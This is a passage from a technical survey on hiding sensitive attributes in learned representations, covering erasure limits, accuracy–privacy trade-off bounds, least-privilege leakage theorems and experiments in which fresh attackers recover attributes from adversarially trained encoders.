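Suppose that, within each group, a classifier has a 95% chance of ranking a random person with Y = 1 above a random person with Y = 0. If the scores are bell-shaped and β = 0.5, LEACE lowers this chance to 79% when the person with Y = 1 comes from the first group and the other from the second. The chance rises to 99% for the opposite pairing, which is less common. Across 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photos and four image models, the predicted losses tracked the measured ones. So the strength of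 the relation between Y and S helps determine the size of the loss, whichever model produced the representation.

Simai and colleagues accept this limit. Their guarantees assume that all the information worth keeping is independent of S, and they note that otherwise, no method can erase S completely and preserve all of that information.

Perfect erasure can ruin a task even when it removes only a small share of the information in a representation. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* shows that, for representations with finitely many possible values, perfect erasure can preserve at most H(Z_0|S) bits of the original representation Z_0, where S is the erased attribute. If Z_0 fully reveals a balanced yes/no attribute, at least one bit is lost, out of perhaps hundreds. But a yes/no task label contains at most one bit, so if the label is closely tied to S, this loss can leave too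 little information to predict it.

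## Why does hiding an attribute cost accuracy?

The erasure experiments point to two reasons why hiding an attribute can lower accuracy. The task label Y and the sensitive attribute S may be related in the population, which makes some loss unavoidable, or the method may discard task information that a better one would keep. Measured accuracy combines the two losses, but theory helps separate them by giving the smallest loss that any method must cause.

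### The triangle inequality

Suppose that 30% of people in one group smile and 70% in the other. If Z reveals nothing about the group, a server that sees only Z must predict "smiling" equally often for both. If it predicts "smiling" for half the people in each group, it predicts too many smiles in the first group and too few in the second, by 20% of the group each time. At least 20% of its predictions in each group must therefore be wrong.

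Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the general version. Let p0 and p1 be the shares of the two groups with Y = 1, and q0 and q1 the shares for which the server predicts Y = 1. By the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

|p0 − p1| ≤ |p0 − q0| + |q0 − q1| + |q1 − p1|

The first and last terms on the right are at most the error rates of the two groups, Err0 and Err1. The middle term is at most the advantage of the best attacker, because an attacker can use the server's prediction as a guess about S. Therefore

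Err0 + Err1 ≥ |p0 − p1| − advantage

With rates of 30% and 70% and no leakage, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 0.4, so the average error is at least 20% for groups of equal size. If the designer tolerates an advantage of 0.1, the minimum average error falls to 15%. The 70% limit on accuracy for the skewed tweets follows in the same way from rates of 80% and 20%.

The bound on the sum of the groups' errors does not depend on the sizes of the groups, but the overall error does. If one group is 90% of the population, an encoder can keep every prediction for that group correct and make all its mistakes in the minority. The overall error is then 4%, but the minority's is 40%. Zhao and Gordon point out that at least one group must have an error of half the difference in rates or more, which is 20% here.

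### Why the best encoder uses S

An encoder can reach the 20% minimum if Z has three values: "smiling", "not smiling" and "no answer". In the group where 30% smile, the encoder outputs "smiling" for everyone who smiles, "not smiling" for another 30% of the group, and "no answer" for the remaining 40%. In the other group, it outputs "not smiling" for the 30% who don't smile, "smiling" for another 30%, and "no answer" for the remaining 40%. Each value is equally common in both groups, so Z does not reveal the group. The server is right about the 60% with an answer and half of the rest, or 80% overall.

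This encoder treats the same expression differently in the two groups, so it has to infer the group from the photo. An encoder given only the smile could not treat the groups differently. As in the example with two film genres, it could hide the group only by sending nothing useful, and the error would be 50%. Deleting evidence about S from the input can therefore make the trade-off worse.

### Separating the losses on census data

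Zhao and Gordon trained a network to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned at least $50,000, with an adversary that tried to predict their gender. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much, a difference of 0.197. The last column below subtracts the gap in predicted rates, |q0 − q1|, from that difference, which gives a valid bound at least as strong as the one that uses the attacker's advantage.

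| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Gap in predicted rates | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 5 closed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The network was already making many mistakes because census answers don't determine income, so it could even out the predicted rates partly by changing which mistakes it made.

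Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added 3.5 points of error but hardly changed the gap. The lower bound rose by only 0.004, while the sum of the errors rose by 0.065. The relation between gender and income therefore explains very little of this extra loss, most of which probably came from the training. However, Zhao and Gordon don't report a fresh attacker's accuracy, so the larger weight may have removed information about gender that the predictions don't show.

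### A valid bound can be very loose

Zhao and colleagues prove a similar bound with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, D_JS. This measures how far apart two distributions are by taking the entropy of their average and subtracting the average of their entropies. If the attacker's advantage is at most D_JS, then

Err0 + Err1 ≥ ½ (√D_JS − √advantage)²

where D_JS compares the distributions of Y in the two groups. With rates of 30% and 70%, the average distribution is 50/50 and has an entropy of 1 bit, while each group's distribution has 0.88 bits. D_JS is therefore 0.12, and with no leakage the bound guarantees a total error of only about 0.06. The triangle bound guarantees 0.4. With an advantage of 0.1, the comparison is 0.0004 against 0.3.

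The proof also uses the triangle inequality, with √D_JS as the distance, but its conversion from distances to error rates is very loose. For a yes/no label, the simpler bound is always at least twice as large. A low value from the Jensen–Shannon formula is therefore no evidence that hiding S will reduce accuracy only slightly.

The same is true of Zhao and colleagues' guarantee on the attacker's error. It gives a minimum error rate of 7% when H*, the uncertainty left about S, is 0.5 bits, whereas Fano's inequality gives 11%. In their experiments, they replaced the unknown H* with the loss of the best adversary they had trained, which overstates the protection if that adversary was weak.

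A more serious limitation is that the guarantee assumes the attacker has no outside information about S. Suppose Z records only whether "over 40" and "lives in a city" match for a person, meaning they are either both true or both false. Suppose also that the two facts are unrelated and each is true of half the population. Z alone reveals nothing about age, so H* is 1 bit. But an attacker who knows where the person lives can use Z to work out their age group with certainty. A company that already holds its users' addresses or purchase histories could be such an attacker.

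Zhang and colleagues derive a similar trade-off and leakage guarantee for encoders that must also resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. They find that attribute privacy also conflicts with this robustness.

### How much task information can survive

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, measure the loss in bits. If the input X determines both Y and S, and both are yes/no variables, the most task information that a perfectly private Z can keep is

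max I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − |p0 − p1| × H(S)

For equal groups with rates of 30% and 70%, this is 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.6 bits. The three-valued encoder achieves this because it determines Y for 60% of people and leaves even odds for the other 40%.

If Z keeps all the information about Y, it must leak at least I(S;Y) bits about S, which is 0.12 here. Removing those 0.12 bits means losing 0.4 bits of task information, more than three times as much. An encoder can also choose at random, for each person, between keeping all the task information and leaking nothing about S. Varying the probability of each choice gives every trade-off on the straight line between the two.

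Any representation that does worse than this line is provably suboptimal. The test is whether

I(S;Z) / I(S;Y) + H(Y|Z) / (|p0 − p1| × H(S)) > 1

Suppose a trained encoder keeps 0.75 bits about Y and leaks 0.10 bits about S. The sum is 0.84 + 0.63 = 1.47, so the encoder fails the test. Mixing the two extreme encoders would keep the same 0.75 bits and leak less than 0.05. Passing the test does not prove that an encoder is optimal, because there may be better trade-offs than those on the line. The test also requires estimating mutual information, which is hard.

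For numerical Y and S, Zhao, Dan and colleagues measure how well Z predicts each one by the share of its variance that Z explains. If Z explains none of the variance in S, it can explain at most 1 − ρ² of the variance in Y, where ρ is the correlation between Y and S. With ρ = 0.6, the limit is 64%. It rises to 73% if Z may explain 1% of the variance in S, and to 90% if Z may explain 10%, so the limit falls by far the fastest as the last traces of S are removed. An encoder can reach these limits if the features of X are Gaussian.

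### The limits of perfect erasure

The limit on perfect erasure mentioned earlier, H(X|S) bits of an original representation X, has a short proof. Since Z depends on S only through X,

I(X;Z) = I(S;Z) + I(X;Z|S)

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero, and the second can never exceed H(X|S).

Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues (2015), in *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints*, study what happens when some leakage is acceptable. Allowing ε bits of leakage raises the limit to at most H(X|S) + ε. A crude method that always works is to release X with probability ε/I(S;X) and otherwise release nothing. They show that this method is optimal when X has two values and is related to S symmetrically. The encoder whose only input is the smile meets these conditions, so if it may leak 0.06 bits, the best it can do is report the smile about half the time.

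*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives an example that reaches the H(X|S) limit. One group has the representations x1 and x2, and the other has x3 and x4. Suppose that in each group 70% of people have the first representation and 30% have the second. The eraser maps x1 and x3 to one value, and x2 and x4 to another. Z then has the same distribution in both groups, and X can be recovered exactly from Z and the group. If the groups are equally large, Z keeps 0.88 of the original 1.88 bits and loses the one bit that identifies the group.

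This works because the two groups' distributions are permutations of each other, with the same probabilities belonging to different points. If the second group is split 50/50 instead, no one-to-one mapping gives both groups the same distribution. The paper's method then assigns representations to outputs partly at random, using a minimum-entropy coupling, which preserves as much information as possible for a chosen output distribution.

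An eraser without randomness cannot reach the H(X|S) limit when the distributions are not permutations of each other. According to the paper, this is true of every eraser, but a random one can reach the limit in this example if it has a third output value. Let the three values have probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%. In the 70/30 group, x1 goes to the first value or the second and x2 goes to the third. In the 50/50 group, x3 goes to the first value and x4 to the second or the third. Both groups now have the same distribution of Z, and Z together with the group still determines X, so all 0.94 bits of H(X|S) survive.

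Reaching the limit doesn't guarantee good accuracy, because H(X|S) measures all information about X, whether or not it is useful for the task. Suppose the four representations stand for smiling and not smiling in each group, all equally common. An eraser that pairs one group's smiles with the other's smiles preserves all the information about who is smiling. Pairing one group's smiles with the other's non-smiles preserves just as many bits about X, but gives the server no information about who is smiling. An eraser that ignores the task could produce either pairing.

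In tests on artificial data, the paper's eraser hid S perfectly and reached the limit when the groups' distributions were permutations of one another. With real text embeddings, it had to estimate the distributions from samples. It leaked less about gender and religion than earlier erasers, but preserved only about as much of the original representation as the other nonlinear erasers.

A perfectly private representation always exists, because a constant Z is perfectly private, but it may not be useful. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) makes this point and adds a limit on how many bits about X the representation may carry. A tight limit further reduces the attainable task information.

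### Computing a trade-off curve with kernels

For real photos or census records, nobody knows the exact distributions that these formulas need. Training encoders with many different penalty weights gives a curve, but each point may reflect poor training. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, avoid this by choosing an objective that has an exact solution:

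maximise (1 − λ) Dep(Z, Y) − λ Dep(Z, S)

Here λ runs from 0 (ignore privacy) towards 1 (ignore the task). Dep, a simplified HSIC, adds up the squared covariances between each number in Z and many functions of S or of Y. Unlike full HSIC, it does not transform Z, which makes an exact solution possible.

For each value of λ, the computation has four steps:

1. Compute tables of the kernel similarities between all pairs of examples, one each for X, Y and S.
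2. Double-centre the tables for Y and S, and combine them as (1 − λ) × (table for Y) − λ × (table for S).
3. Solve an eigenvalue problem that finds functions of X with the highest scores under the combined table. A constraint keeps the functions nearly uncorrelated, so that they don't repeat one another.
4. Use the functions with non-negative eigenvalues as the numbers in Z.

A positive eigenvalue means that a function adds more to the task term than the privacy term takes away. As λ rises, fewer functions have positive eigenvalues, so Z gets shorter. In a test on artificial data, fixing Z's length at 15 gave a worse trade-off and prevented the attribute from being completely hidden.

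The solution is the global optimum for this objective and this family of encoders. Sadeghi and colleagues call the resulting curve near-optimal because the objective uses proxies for the task loss and complete independence.

Dep's main weakness is that it can be zero when Z still reveals S. Like plain covariance, it doesn't detect a difference between two groups whose representations have the same average but different spreads. Sadeghi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that Z and the functions of S are approximately jointly normal, in which case zero covariance implies independence. They argue that Z is a short summary of a very long list of kernel similarities, and that such summaries tend to be close to normal. If the assumption fails, Dep only detects whether the average of Z depends on S.

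This argument is weak for a yes/no attribute, because any function of such an attribute takes at most two values and so cannot be close to normally distributed, regardless of Z. Sadeghi and colleagues offer some empirical support instead. In their experiments, Dep fell roughly as other measures of dependence fell, and approached zero when they did.

### Folktables and CelebA

Sadeghi and colleagues tested the method on two real datasets. Folktables contains US census records, and they used those of about 76,000 people in Washington State and 197,000 in New York. The task was to predict employment while hiding age. CelebA has about 203,000 photos of celebrities. The task was to recognise high cheekbones while hiding the combination of gender and age group, using 256 features that an ordinary network had computed from each photo.

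The kernel method gave considerably better trade-offs than adversarial training and a gradient-trained HSIC penalty. Adversarial training varied a lot between runs on Folktables. In theory, the HSIC penalty detects every kind of dependence, but it still did worse than the kernel method. Sadeghi and colleagues attribute this to training that isn't guaranteed to reach the global optimum. So at least part of the older methods' accuracy loss was avoidable.

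On CelebA, a simpler method that measures only linear dependence did just as well, probably because both the label and the hidden attribute are categorical. Deleting age from the Folktables inputs made the trade-off slightly worse, which is consistent with the encoder needing information about S to hide it.

These experiments measured how much the predictions of Y varied between groups, not how well a newly trained attacker could predict S from Z. So they are good evidence that adversarial training and HSIC penalties can reduce accuracy more than necessary, but weaker evidence about privacy.

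### Limits of the labels and limits of the data

*Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) estimates two trade-off curves. The label-space curve shows what an ideal classifier could achieve if it knew Y and S exactly, so it depends only on how the two are related. The data-space curve shows the best a model could learn from the actual inputs. Results between the curves may be possible with more or better data, but results above the label-space curve are impossible.

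Their method for estimating the curves, U-FaTE, trains a neural network on the raw inputs and applies a kernel solution to its features. They developed it partly because the earlier kernel method did not cover the full range of trade-offs in their tests.

The position of the label-space curve depends on the requirement. Under equalised odds, it is almost flat at 100% accuracy, because a perfect classifier has no false positives or false negatives in any group. Hiding S from someone who sees the predictions requires demographic parity, meaning equal predicted rates in every group, and a perfect classifier violates this whenever Y is more common in one group than in another. Hiding S can therefore reduce accuracy even when equalised odds would not.

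On CelebA and Folktables, the two curves differed by up to about 20 percentage points of accuracy under demographic parity. That part of the error comes from information missing from the inputs, so a better penalty on S would not remove it.

Dehdashtian and colleagues found no trade-off on FairFace, where the task was to predict sex and hide race, and the two were nearly unrelated in the data. Under demographic parity, adversarial training reached 92.5% accuracy with an unfairness score of 6.1, compared with 94.4% and 3.1 for the estimated data-space optimum. Since accuracy and fairness could both improve at once, the shortfall looks like a failure of adversarial training.

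This comparison probably makes the estimated optimum look better than it should, because Dehdashtian and colleagues computed it on all the data without holding any back for testing. But U-FaTE isn't guaranteed to find the true optimum, so it could also underestimate what is possible. Some networks trained on much larger image collections did better than the estimated data-space curve on FairFace, which is possible because the curve describes only what a model can learn from that dataset.

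### When Y and S are independent

If Y and S are independent and the input determines Y, hiding S need not reduce accuracy. The encoder can send Y itself, which is all the server needs and contains no information about S. The triangle bound is then zero, and the formula for task information gives the full H(Y).

If the input does not determine Y, hiding S can still lower accuracy. Suppose 40% of people smile in each of two equally large groups. Every photo of the first group is clear, but half the photos of the second group are too blurry to show a smile. The best guess for a blurry photo is "not smiling", which gives 90% accuracy overall. But the server predicts a smile for 40% of the first group and only 20% of the second, so its predictions reveal something about the group. The most accurate way to equalise the rates is to answer "smiling" for a random 40% of the blurry photos, which lowers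 accuracy to 88%.

Small samples can have a similar effect. If half of each group smiles in the population, the shares who smile in random samples of 100 people from each group will typically differ by about 7 percentage points. A penalty computed on those samples can push the encoder to discard information about smiling in order to remove a relation that doesn't exist in the population.

Even when hiding S doesn't reduce accuracy on one task, it may reduce it substantially on another. Removing all information about age might not affect a smile detector, but it would make a model that estimates age-related health risks from the same representation much less accurate. The more attributes a designer hides, the more likely it is that at least one of them is related to Y.

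## Can a representation reveal the task label and nothing else?

Hiding named attributes protects only the attributes the designer thought of. A more ambitious goal is a representation that reveals the task label Y and nothing else, so that a server could recognise a smile without learning any other fact about the person. This goal corresponds to the least-privilege principle in computer security, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder introduced in 1975. Under that principle, every program and user should have only the access needed for the job. Osia and colleagues were among those who proposed it as a goal for representations. Stadler and colleagues were the first to define it formally, and they then proved that, under realistic assumptions, useful representations cannot fully meet it. The proof is sound, but the leakage it shows to be unavoidable is much smaller than that conclusion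 suggests.

*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) uses "least privilege" differently, to mean limiting which of a language model's internal computations a request can reach.

### What the label itself reveals

A server that learns whether someone is smiling also learns whatever can be inferred from that. If 30% of people smile in one group and 70% smile in another of equal size, someone who knows only the label can guess a person's group correctly 70% of the time, by choosing the second group for everyone who smiles and the first for everyone else. Without the label, the best guess is right 50% of the time. Stadler and colleagues call this the task's fundamental leakage, meaning how accurately the best attacker can guess the sensitive attribute S from the task label Y alone. An encoder can reduce it only by making the task predictions worse, and the bounds for a single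 named attribute measure how much worse.

Fundamental leakage can be hard to anticipate. In LFWA+, the face photo dataset Stadler and colleagues used, the labels "attractive" and "male" have a correlation of −0.31. An app that rates attractiveness therefore reveals something about gender, even if it sends only the rating. The attacker gains little in this case, but few users would expect it. Stadler and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every attribute that a label reveals. They suggest that providers test the especially sensitive ones and tell users the results.

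Privacy is harder to protect when the prediction is itself the sensitive value. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* notes that the attack may then amount to reading the output. Stadler (2024), in *On the fundamental limits of privacy-enhancing technologies*, describes a similar problem with contact-tracing apps, whose core function carries some risks that no design choice can remove.

### Defining "nothing else"

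A definition that limits the attacker's gain about every attribute other than Y fails, because some of those attributes are almost identical to Y. For example, an attribute that equals Y for everyone except one person in a million is technically different from Y, but any Z that reveals Y reveals almost all of it.

Stadler and colleagues therefore compare two attackers, one who knows only Y and one who knows both Z and Y:

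gain beyond Y = log2 (accuracy with Z and Y / accuracy with Y alone)

A representation Z satisfies the least-privilege principle with parameter γ if this gain is at most γ bits for every attribute S. If γ = 0, Z reveals nothing beyond the label, and if γ = 1, Z can at most double anyone's chance of guessing any attribute. This definition allows leakage that follows from the label, which methods that hide a named attribute completely do not. But it covers every attribute, including ones that depend partly on chance.

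### The theorem

Suppose that every label is possible for every input:

P(Y = y | X = x) > 0 for all x and y

This holds if the people who label the photos sometimes make mistakes, so that even a broad grin has some chance of the label "not smiling". Stadler and colleagues prove that, in this case,

utility ≤ γ

Utility can be measured as either the mutual information I(Y;Z) or the gain in task accuracy over the baseline guess. By the second measure, a representation Z that allows 95% accuracy on a balanced label has a utility of log2(0.95/0.50) = 0.93 bits. Z must then make some attribute at least 1.9 times as easy to guess, even for someone who already knows the label. This applies to any encoder, regardless of how it was trained.

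The proof uses maximal leakage, a measure from Issa and colleagues. It is the largest gain that Z gives about any attribute, and it has a simple formula:

L(X→Z) = log2 Σ max P(z|x)

The sum runs over the possible outputs z, and the maximum is over the inputs x. So for each output, one finds the input most likely to produce it, then adds up those probabilities. An encoder that always sends the same output has a sum of 1 and leaks nothing. One that sends a yes or a no, without randomness, has a sum of 2 and leaks one bit. The argument then takes three steps:

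1. If the attacker already knows the label, the maximum covers only the inputs that can have that label. The leakage beyond Y is the value for the worst label.
2. If every input can have every label, knowing the label rules out no input. The leakage beyond Y therefore equals L(X→Z).
3. Y is one of the attributes that L(X→Z) covers, so L(X→Z) is at least the gain in task accuracy. It is also never smaller than I(Y;Z).

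The second step is the surprising one, because one would expect an attacker who already knows Y to gain less from Z.

### When the label is an exact function of the input

If the input determines the label, the encoder can compute the label and send it. Z then equals Y, so γ is 0 and utility is as high as possible. One such label is whether a sensor reading exceeds a threshold. Smiling and attractiveness are not labels of this kind, because annotators can disagree about them. When every label is possible for every input, γ can be 0 only if Z is independent of X, which makes Z useless.

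Stadler and colleagues leave the cases in between for future work, but a small example shows that the theorem can fail there. Suppose 45% of photos show a clear smile, 45% clearly show none, and 10% are ambiguous, with either label equally likely. The encoder sends the correct answer for clear photos and flips a coin for ambiguous ones. The server is right 95% of the time, a utility of 0.93 bits. An attacker who knows that the label is "smiling" can rule out the clear non-smiles. Among the remaining photos, the highest probability that the encoder sends "yes" is 1 and the highest probability that it sends "no" is ½, so the leakage beyond Y is log2 1.5 = 0.58 bits, well below the utility. By symmetry, the other label gives the same result.

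Suppose annotators also mislabel one clear photo in a billion. Every label is then possible for every photo, so the theorem applies again, and the same encoder's leakage jumps from 0.58 bits to 1 even though nobody's privacy has noticeably changed. This happens because the formula depends on which inputs are possible but does not depend on how probable they are. Issa and colleagues encounter the same discontinuity in estimating maximal leakage from data. They show that no fixed number of samples is enough unless one knows a lower limit on the probability of the rarest input.

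### How much has to leak?

A phone could run the whole model and send only the predicted label. If the two labels are equally common and the prediction is wrong for 5% of people with each label, then by the theorem the prediction must leak at least 0.93 bits about some attribute beyond what Y reveals.

One such attribute is a numbered tag. Everyone whose prediction is correct gets a random number from 1 to 19, and everyone whose prediction is wrong gets 20. Each tag belongs to 5% of people, so an attacker who knows only the label guesses the tag correctly 5% of the time. An attacker who also has the prediction can check whether it matches the label, and is right 95% × 1/19 + 5% = 10% of the time. This doubles the chance of a correct guess, which is a gain of one bit. The attribute in the general proof has the same structure. It splits common inputs into random pieces until no piece is more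 common than the rarest input. Issa and colleagues call this construction shattering.

Nobody has a reason to keep such a tag secret. The attacker's accuracy also rose by only five percentage points, which is the most it can rise for any attribute. An attacker who has only the label can copy the strategy of one who has both the label and the prediction, using the label in place of the prediction. Their guesses can then differ only when the prediction is wrong, which happens 5% of the time.

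For a binary attribute, the label-only attacker is right at least half the time, so the gain beyond Y is at most log2(0.55/0.50) = 0.14 bits, compared with a utility of 0.93. A predicted label therefore reveals little beyond the task label, at least for binary attributes such as gender.

The result also depends on using a worst-case measure of leakage. Stadler and colleagues compare their definition with the earlier minimum necessary information principle, which measures leakage beyond the label as an average, I(X;Z|Y). By that measure, the predicted label leaks 0.29 bits and has a utility of 0.71 bits, so utility can exceed leakage.

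However, even a single bit can do harm. If an app answers "yes" for only 1% of people, its maximal leakage is at most one bit, but a "yes" can raise the probability of a linked attribute from 1% to 100%. Maximal leakage averages over outputs, so it gives little weight to rare ones. Issa and colleagues recommend a stricter measure for secrets such as medical data, where even a small chance of exposure may be unacceptable. Leakage also accumulates over multiple answers. Thirty-three unrelated yes/no answers have 8.6 billion possible combinations, more than the number of people alive.

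Sending only the prediction also requires running the whole model on the phone, which split inference is meant to avoid. The theorem sets a minimum for how much a longer representation leaks, but the actual amount may be far higher.

### Twelve attributes of a face

Experiments are better evidence about that. Stadler and colleagues chose 12 yes/no attributes from LFWA+, mostly matters of judgement, so that their assumption about labels would be plausible. They used each attribute in turn as the task, tried to infer the others, and averaged the results over five runs. The encoder was a small convolutional network, and Z was its last-layer representation. One attacker knew only the label and guessed the value of S that most often accompanied it. The other also had Z and used a random forest to infer S.

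For every task, the gain beyond Y about at least one attribute exceeded the network's utility. Besides the smile detector's leak about the label "White", the oval-face detector revealed a lot about gender, and the heavy-makeup detector revealed pale skin and attractiveness. These are ordinary attributes that people may well want to hide, and the theorem does not imply that they will leak.

Stadler and colleagues then used gradient reversal, with a penalty weight of 100, to hide whichever attribute had leaked most. That attribute leaked less, but in every case the attacker's gain about some other attribute still exceeded the utility. Hiding one attribute could also make another leak more, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect.

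The result was the same for photos with a larger network and with representations from earlier layers, and for 5.2 million Texas hospital records with a network designed for tables. For census data, the task was to predict income, and Stadler and colleagues trained the encoder with the maximum-entropy loss. They tested four attributes (age, education, race and sex), and the attacker's gain exceeded the utility for two of them.

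Some of these results may reflect a lopsided task label more than severe leakage. If 90% of people share one task label, even perfect predictions have a utility of only log2(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits, and an attacker's gain about a balanced attribute can easily exceed that.

None of the training methods was designed to remove everything except the task label. Ordinary training doesn't penalize an encoder for retaining information about race, and gradient reversal targets only the attribute the designer names. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that hiding one attribute leaves others exposed, but weak evidence about encoders that compress their output much more than these did.

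### Does least privilege cost less than noise?

Some researchers had hoped that least privilege would limit leakage with less loss of accuracy than differential privacy. Stadler and colleagues reject this, partly because local differential privacy implies least privilege. Local differential privacy with parameter ε keeps the sum in the formula for maximal leakage at or below 2^ε, so the leakage is at most ε bits. Adding enough noise to meet this standard therefore guarantees least privilege with γ = ε, and the theorem then caps utility at ε bits.

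The two requirements share a cap, but least privilege can reduce accuracy far less than local differential privacy at the same parameter value. Issa and colleagues show that local differential privacy is strictly more demanding unless the output is independent of the input. In the example with 95% accurate predictions, a phone can send the prediction without noise and satisfy least privilege with γ = 1. To satisfy local differential privacy with ε = 1, it has to reverse the prediction one time in three, which lowers accuracy from 95% to 65%. However, the theorem does rule out keeping 95% accuracy with γ much below 1.

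In return for the noise, local differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee than least privilege. It limits what every possible output reveals about every person, rather than just an average over the population.

### Weaker requirements

Stadler and colleagues suggest two ways to get a better trade-off. One is to study tasks in which some labels are impossible for some inputs, as in the example with ambiguous photos. The other is to protect a smaller class of attributes, such as those that an algorithm can identify efficiently. They point out that the second approach would need different mathematics and would abandon the promise to leak "nothing else". But giving up protection for random tags would matter little.

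One option is to restrict the secrets to yes/no attributes, which is known as binary maximal leakage. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) reports that this restriction allows better utility, which fits the difference between 0.14 bits and 1 bit for the predicted label. Cadir and Shkel (2025), in *On the Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy & Binary Maximal Leakage*, combine it with local differential privacy and study how much utility is possible when an encoder must satisfy both.

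*Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2023) starts from an impossibility result by Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor. Suppose someone publishes the average height of Lithuanian women, and an attacker already knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than that average. The attacker can then work out her exact height. Since attackers may have any background knowledge, no useful release can prevent every such inference.

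Saeidian and colleagues respond by protecting only attributes that are hard to predict. They measure leakage separately for each output z, as the largest factor by which z raises the probability of any input. If the logarithm of that factor never exceeds ε bits, no output can reveal with certainty an attribute whose most common value has a share below 2^−ε. This measure also gives a high value to a rare "yes", which maximal leakage underrates. An answer that applies to 1% of people leaks log2 100 = 6.6 bits. The approach suits population averages better than photos. With ε = 1, an output could still completely reveal a balanced attribute such as gender.

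No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to respond directly to the theorem, but several from 2026 deal with the same trade-off. *Beyond Homophily* (2026) studies networks of linked records, where the secret is which records are connected. If the connections help to predict the label, a representation that keeps all the label information must also keep some information about the connections. The paper treats any further information about the connections as excess to remove, much as Stadler and colleagues separate fundamental leakage from the rest.

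For language models in split inference, *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) derives the simpler limit that Z cannot contain more information about the answer than about the prompt. This limit doesn't support the paper's conclusion that raising utility necessarily raises potential leakage. An encoder whose output contains 100 bits about the prompt and half a bit about the answer could be changed to keep more information about the answer while discarding most of the information about the prompt.

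Representations that are equally useful can therefore differ greatly in privacy. *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (2026) makes this point about the sensor data that robots export. The paper measures each kind of inference separately for representations that meet the same standard on the task, rather than combining the risks into a single privacy score.

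## Can a new attacker recover what was removed?

Theory bounds how much any encoder can hide, but finding out what a particular encoder leaks requires an attack. The easiest attacker to use is the training adversary, since it already exists when training ends. Even if its accuracy has fallen to that of the baseline guess, a new classifier often recovers S from Z, because the encoder has only learned to defeat the adversary it was trained against.

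### Why a defeated adversary proves little

During training, the encoder changes after every batch, so the adversary is always slightly out of date. A new attacker has an easier task because the encoder is now fixed.

The inversion trap can cause oscillation that makes the adversary's accuracy misleading. As an extreme case, suppose S is a balanced yes/no attribute, and one number in Z is +1 for people with S = 1 and −1 for everyone else. Each time the adversary learns this rule, the encoder swaps the signs. If the adversary is right about everyone in half the batches and wrong about everyone in the other half, its average accuracy is 50%, the same as under perfect privacy, even though Z reveals S completely in every batch. The swaps end when training ends, and a new classifier can then learn the rule from a few examples.

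The encoder can also move the information to a part of Z that the adversary does not currently use. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, tried to prevent this while removing gender and ethnicity from the representations that face recognition systems store. They trained the adversary on representations from earlier batches as well as current ones, so that it could still detect the information in places where the encoder had put it before. In their tests, this made almost no difference to what new attackers could recover.

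### Race, gender and age in tweets

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) directly compared a training adversary with a fresh attacker. They trained small recurrent networks to predict either whether a tweet mentioned another user or whether it was positive or negative. The positive and negative labels came from emojis, which they deleted from the text. The hidden attribute was the author's race, gender or age group (18–34 or 35 and over). As in the erasure tests on tweets, the race labels actually reflect dialect.

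Each experiment used at least 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that random guessing would be 50% accurate on the task and 50% accurate on the attribute. They trained the encoder with gradient reversal, then froze it and trained a new attacker on the same tweets, using the same architecture as the training adversary.

| Task | Hidden attribute | Attacker without protection | Fresh attacker after adversarial training | Task accuracy before and after |
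|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

The training adversary's accuracy was around 50% in every case. In the sentiment experiment it was 49.0%, seven points below the fresh attacker's. With 10,000 test tweets, the standard error is half a point, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Adversarial training removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over chance in predicting race in the sentiment experiment, but only about a sixth of its advantage in predicting gender.

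When Elazar and Goldberg attacked the encoder on 166,000 tweets that had not been used in its adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy on race rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. Newly trained attackers could also recover the attributes from the training tweets, so the encoder had not simply overfitted by hiding race only in those tweets.

Some authors were much more exposed than an accuracy of 56% suggests. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment ten times and had each run's attacker label all the test tweets. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 tweets, and they were right about 776 of them, or 82%. If all ten had guessed at random, at least nine would have agreed on only about 215 tweets and been right about half of those. A real attacker would see the output of just one encoder, so could not pick out these tweets in the same way, but the leak clearly affects some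 tweets more than others. The exposed tweets tended to contain rarer words, which Elazar and Goldberg think appeared too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to disguise.

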